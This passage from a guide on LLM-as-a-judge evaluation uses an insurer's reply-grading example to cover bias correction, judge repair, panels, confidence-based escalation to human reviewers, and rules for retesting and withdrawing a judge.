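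Even when a check finds no clear difference between the judge's error rates on two models, correcting both with shared rates can still give a wrong result. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* between the two models included zero. The true gap in accuracy was 0.3 points, but the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

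More verdicts can't replace the missing labels. A better-than-chance judge's pass/fail verdicts can still rank the candidates if its error rates are the same for each one, as explained earlier. But Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that with three or more score levels, even unlimited verdicts may not recover the ranking without further assumptions.

### Individual verdicts

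The insurer can't tell which replies are faulty from a correct estimate of the failure rate. In the month with 10,000 replies, the judge's 700 flags include 400 real faults and 300 false alarms. The 9,300 replies it passed include another 600 faulty ones. The correction raises the estimate from 700 faulty replies to 1,000 but doesn't change the judge's verdict on any reply.

A flagged reply therefore has a 57% chance of being faulty, and a passed reply has a 6.5% chance. The insurer can report a 10% failure rate to its board, with the margin of error, but the customers who received the 600 missed replies still have the wrong information. To act on single replies, the insurer needs a judge with adequate sensitivity and specificity, or people to check the doubtful ones.

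## Repair a failed judge and decide when to test again

How to repair a failed judge depends on why it fails. Suppose the insurer's judge has missed 40 faults among the replies set aside for adjusting it. A claims handler can read them, guess the cause of each miss and test each guess by changing one thing. For example, if the judge missed a wrong refund period but flags it once the prompt states the right one, it missed the fault because it lacked that fact.

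| Cause | How to confirm it | Remedy | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The verdict changes when the prompt contains the fact | A verified reference answer, source material or a stronger judge | The reference is wrong, or the stronger judge lacks the fact too |
| Vague criterion | Handlers also read the criterion in different ways | Several narrow yes-or-no checks | The checks omit something, or they reject sound outputs |
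| Bad arithmetic | The judge has the right figures but the wrong result | Ordinary code | The judge gives the code the wrong figures |
| Lost track of a long chain | The judge catches the error when it sees only the relevant part | Separate checks on self-contained blocks | The division into blocks changes the argument |
| Unstable verdict | Repeated runs disagree | Fixed wording, quoted evidence or a majority of several runs | The verdict becomes stable but is still wrong |

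The insurer should not use the test outputs for this, or it will need new ones for the next test.

### Split a vague criterion into narrow checks

A judge asked whether a reply is "complete" must first decide what a complete reply contains. The insurer can instead ask whether the reply states the refund period and whether it lists the documents the customer must send.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared several ways of grading a set of reports. When the prompt asked only for an overall verdict, the judges passed every correct report but also passed 75% to 100% of the reports with a missing finding. Six hand-written checks caught every flaw and still passed 95.8% of the correct reports. The same six checks written as a paragraph did about as well, so their content mattered more than the list format.

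Badly chosen checks can make a judge useless. With a list of 12 automatically generated checks, no judge passed more than 4.2% of the correct reports. Using only the first four of those checks raised one judge's pass rate to 20.8%. An output has to meet every check, so a single unnecessary one can make the judge reject nearly everything. The insurer should try new checks on some good replies before using them.

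Judges also tend to agree more closely with people on yes-or-no checks than on checks that allow partial credit. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports, replacing three grades with two raised agreement from an F1 of about 0.55 to about 0.73. Some of that gain arises because two raters match more often by chance when they have fewer options.

### Leave calculations to code

In the repair bill example from the section on multi-step reasoning, a judge can copy the costs of parts and labour and the excess from the documents, and a program can calculate the payout and compare it with the candidate's answer. The program won't make arithmetic mistakes, but the payout will still be wrong if the judge copies the excess from another customer's policy, so the insurer should test how accurately the judge copies figures.

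A program should also add up weighted scores, as *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* recommends for drilling reports. The total will still be wrong if the judge gives a wrong score.

Code can sometimes replace the judge on a whole criterion, such as a word limit. *Agreement Without Alignment* did this only where the code matched the majority of five judges at least 90% of the time, but didn't measure whether this improved grading. Human labels would be a better standard for checking the code, because the judges' majority may be wrong.

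### Check a long argument in blocks

Checking each step of a long argument on its own can hide the connections between steps. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, divide a mathematical proof into larger blocks that make sense by themselves:

1. A model rewrites the proof in ordinary language as a set of blocks. Each one states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them.
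2. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the earlier results it relies on are correct.
3. Another call reads all the objections and decides which ones matter. It can ignore typos, for example.
4. The user can repeat the process and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

One proof for a competition problem showed that a set could not contain both *d* and −*d*, but later treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The block with the later argument also contained the earlier result, so the model could compare the two and catch the mistake.

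Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems, in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors.

| Method, one run | Precision (reported errors that were real) | Recall (known errors found) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Separate blocks | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The difference in recall is about three errors, so this test alone is weak evidence. But checking in blocks also found more errors in a larger set of 100 mathematics papers that their authors later corrected. Even after eight runs, it missed roughly 40% of the known errors in those papers.

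The rewriting step can introduce or remove an error. To reduce this risk, Barkallah and colleagues had a model compare the blocks with the original proof and correct any differences. They tested this only on mathematical proofs and only with OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether a small local judge could rewrite an insurance assessment reliably.

### Make verdicts more repeatable

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combines three remedies for unstable scores. It keeps the rubric's wording fixed, requires the judge to support its scores with evidence from the text, then adjusts the scores to match the scale people use. Across four benchmarks, the combination improved agreement with human scores in most cases, and removing any one of the remedies made the results worse. Quoted evidence is less useful for judging qualities of the whole text, such as tone.

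Greater agreement between judges does not show that a repair has worked. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, giving every judge the same fixed checklist raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82. The researchers had not yet compared the judges with human experts, so the checklist could have led them all to make the same mistakes.

### Use a stronger judge

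A stronger judge is most useful when the verdict requires reasoning or general knowledge. It can't supply private facts such as the insurer's refund period, and if it runs on a remote service, the insurer may not be allowed to send it customers' details.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared stronger models with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. GPT-6 Astra cost 277 times as much per verdict as JEV. The last row uses GPT-5.4 instead.

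| Material | JEV | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Answers checked against evidence (HaluEval) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Hard questions with right and wrong answers (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| General responses with no reference | 53.5% | 56.0% |

GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench and got the other 15 wrong too. On the general responses, both judges were close to guessing, so paying for the stronger one would have helped little.

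A user can save money by sending the stronger judge only the pairs where the cheaper one is unsure. In one test on 1,610 pairs, the cheaper judge, JEV, decided a pair if it was at least 90% confident, and GPT-6 decided the other 31.5%. Together they were 93.4% accurate and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, which was 92.5% accurate. On two harder sets they matched GPT-6's accuracy, but GPT-6 decided 74% of the pairs and the combination cost only a quarter less.

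### Combine several judges

A panel combines the judgements of several judges by majority vote or averaging. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early case for panels. On three sets of questions with reference answers, a panel of three cheaper models from different companies agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, at about an eighth to a seventh of the cost.

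GPT-4 was a weak comparison, however. On one set, its κ rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when the prompt included an instruction not to overthink. Comparing the panel with its own best member is a harder test. That comparison is also possible in later studies by Laddha and colleagues, Reese and colleagues, and Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*).

| Study and task | Panel | Best single member |
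|---|---|---|
| Verga and colleagues, Natural Questions | κ 0.763 | κ 0.749 |
| Verga and colleagues, TriviaQA | κ 0.906 | κ 0.902 |
| Verga and colleagues, HotpotQA | κ 0.867 | κ 0.873 |
| Laddha and colleagues, matching a reference | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| Reese and colleagues, replies about psychosis | κ 0.74 | κ 0.75 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
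| Kohli, choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Panels gain little because their members make many of the same mistakes. Kohli measures this with a standard formula:

effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. On MNLI, nine judges from seven model families had an *r* of 0.391, so they were worth only 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could provide more than 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since people often disagreed about the same sentence pairs.

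Choosing judges from different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. At those rates, three judges from one family are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families to about 1.8. The study's panel of 21 judge configurations still outperformed each judge alone. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that replacing one or two strong but redundant panel members with weaker ones could raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But finding good replacements requires human labels, and someone with enough labels can usually just choose the best single judge.

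Debate did worse than voting in the tests by Laddha and colleagues. Three judges read and criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. In the reported debates, final accuracy was 0.69 to 3.29 points below that of the strongest judge alone. The researchers suggest that a confident but wrong judge can cause a correct one to change its verdict. They tested only one form of debate, and only on right-or-wrong verdicts with a reference answer.

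### Send doubtful cases to people

If no repair makes the judge good enough, it may still be able to handle the clear cases while people handle the rest. The insurer then needs a threshold for how confident the judge must be. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a way to choose one:

1. People label a random sample of outputs, and the judge gives each one a verdict and a confidence score.
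2. The user starts with a high threshold and counts the disagreements between judge and people above it.
3. The user calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If there are *x* disagreements among *n* outputs, this is the largest rate at which a result of *x* or fewer would still have at least a 10% chance of occurring.
4. The user lowers the threshold in steps and stops before this limit exceeds the rate the user is willing to accept.

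Agreement on cases above the chosen threshold then meets the target with 90% confidence. Jung and colleagues tested the method with 500 labelled examples and a series of three judges, from the cheapest to the strongest. The judges kept 55.7% of the summary cases with a target of 90% agreement, and 63.2% of the chat cases with a target of 85%. Each target was met in about 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When the researchers used GPT-4 alone and chose the threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the upper limit, they met the targets only about half the time.

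The method needs a useful confidence score, but judges' confidence scores tend to be too high. Jung and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by giving the judge several sets of human-labelled examples and averaging its answers. For GPT-4, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 to 10 percentage points on one dataset.

### A worked example with 1,000 replies

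Because faults are rare, a fault rate of at most 5% among the replies the insurer passes automatically is a better target than overall agreement. Suppose the insurer labels 500 random replies, 50 of which are faulty, and the judge estimates the probability that each reply is sound.

| Threshold | Replies passed | Faulty replies among them | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
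| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.90 | 350 | 11 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 18 | 4.5% | 6.1% |

The insurer chooses 0.90. At 0.80 the observed rate is still below 5%, but the true rate could easily be higher.

Of the next 1,000 replies, the judge would pass about 700, including about 22 faulty ones. People would read the other 300, which contain about 78 of the 100 faulty replies. At five minutes a reply, that takes 25 hours, compared with 83 hours to read all 1,000. The insurer still has to decide whether missing about 22 faulty replies is acceptable.

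### Why confidence can fail on unfamiliar material

The guarantee applies only if new outputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of change by choosing thresholds on some candidates' responses and applying them to responses from other candidates. The targets still held in more than 90% of runs, but all the questions came from the same website.

A change of task can do more damage. On the general responses in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, three judges were right 53.5% to 56.0% of the time, while their average confidence was 91% to 96%. JEV's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold would have helped.

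Suppose 100 of the insurer's next 1,000 replies are about marine insurance, which the labelled sample did not cover. The judge confidently passes 80 of them, but 16 of those, or one in five, are faulty. Because it also passes 630 replies on other topics, of which only about 20 are faulty, the overall share of passed replies that are faulty rises only to 5.1%. People should read all marine replies until the insurer has labelled enough of them.

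### A company judge tested on 60 replies

*Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (Chhabra, Medrano and Verma, 2026) describes a judge for technical-support assistants at Dell. GPT-4 scores each reply from 0 to 1 on eight qualities, and a program combines the scores into a weighted total. The researchers propose using the total to approve new versions of an assistant and to monitor it in live use, but they report results only on 469 past support cases.

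To validate the judge, two experts gave yes-or-no verdicts on three of the qualities for 60 replies. The judge agreed with them 88% of the time on invented facts, 91% on whether commands and identifiers were intact, and 84% on whether the advice suited the case. Because the replies came from the company's own work and half answered longer queries, the test gives better evidence about this job than a public benchmark would.

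With 60 replies, the 84% figure has a 95% interval of about 73% to 91%. The main text doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other or how many faults the judge caught. The judge's average score for identifiers was at least 0.93, which suggests that identifier faults were rare. A judge that never flagged one might also have agreed with the experts about 91% of the time.

Neither 84% nor 91% is a possible share of 60, so the researchers may have left out replies on which the two experts disagreed, since those had no majority verdict. That would have made the test easier. Nobody compared the other five qualities with human verdicts, yet they make up 60% of the total that would decide whether to release a new version.

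Chhabra and colleagues also repeated the grading with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. On short queries, GPT-4's grades had shown no clear difference between two candidates (p = 0.65), but Llama's grades showed a clear one (p = 0.0005). A company that changed judges could therefore reach a different decision from the same replies.

### Changes that call for a new test

Some changes require new labels, while for others it is enough to run the judge again on the old ones.

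| What changed | What the insurer can reuse | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version or settings | The labelled outputs | Run the judge on them again and choose a new threshold |
| Prompt | The labelled outputs, if nobody used them to write the new prompt | The same |
| Candidate | The rubric | Label outputs from the new candidate |
| Topic mix | Labels for the existing topics | Reweight them and label outputs on any new topics |
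| Criterion or company policy | The outputs | Label them again under the new rule |

The insurer should test the judge again for each new candidate, even if customers ask the same questions, because Singh and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on newer candidates' responses. If the judge runs on a remote service, the insurer should also save about 100 outputs and run the judge on them every week. A sudden change in its verdicts may mean that the provider has changed the model. This check needs no new labels, but it can't detect a change in customers' questions.

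### A monthly sample and a rule for withdrawal

Some changes happen gradually, so the insurer also needs regular human checks. People already read every reply below the threshold, but nobody reads the ones the judge passes automatically. Each month, a handler could label 200 of these passed replies, chosen at random and mixed with others so that the handler doesn't know the judge's verdicts. A second handler should check each apparent fault.

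The insurer should write down its rule for withdrawing the judge before starting. If the true rate is still 3.1%, about six of the 200 replies will be faulty. The insurer might withdraw the judge if it finds 16 or more. It would find that many in fewer than one month in 20 even if the rate had risen to the 5% limit, but in about six months out of seven if the rate had reached 10%.

The rule is much less sensitive to a small rise. At a true rate of 7%, the insurer would find 16 or more faults in only about a third of months. Adding up the last three months and setting a limit of 40 faults in 600 replies would detect the same rise about two-thirds of the time. Some errors should also be enough to withdraw the judge if they happen even once, such as passing a reply that tells a customer a cancelled policy is still in force.

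Once the judge is withdrawn, people go back to reading every reply until a repaired judge passes a new test. They should also recheck the replies the judge has approved since the last satisfactory sample, starting with the topics where a mistake harms customers most.
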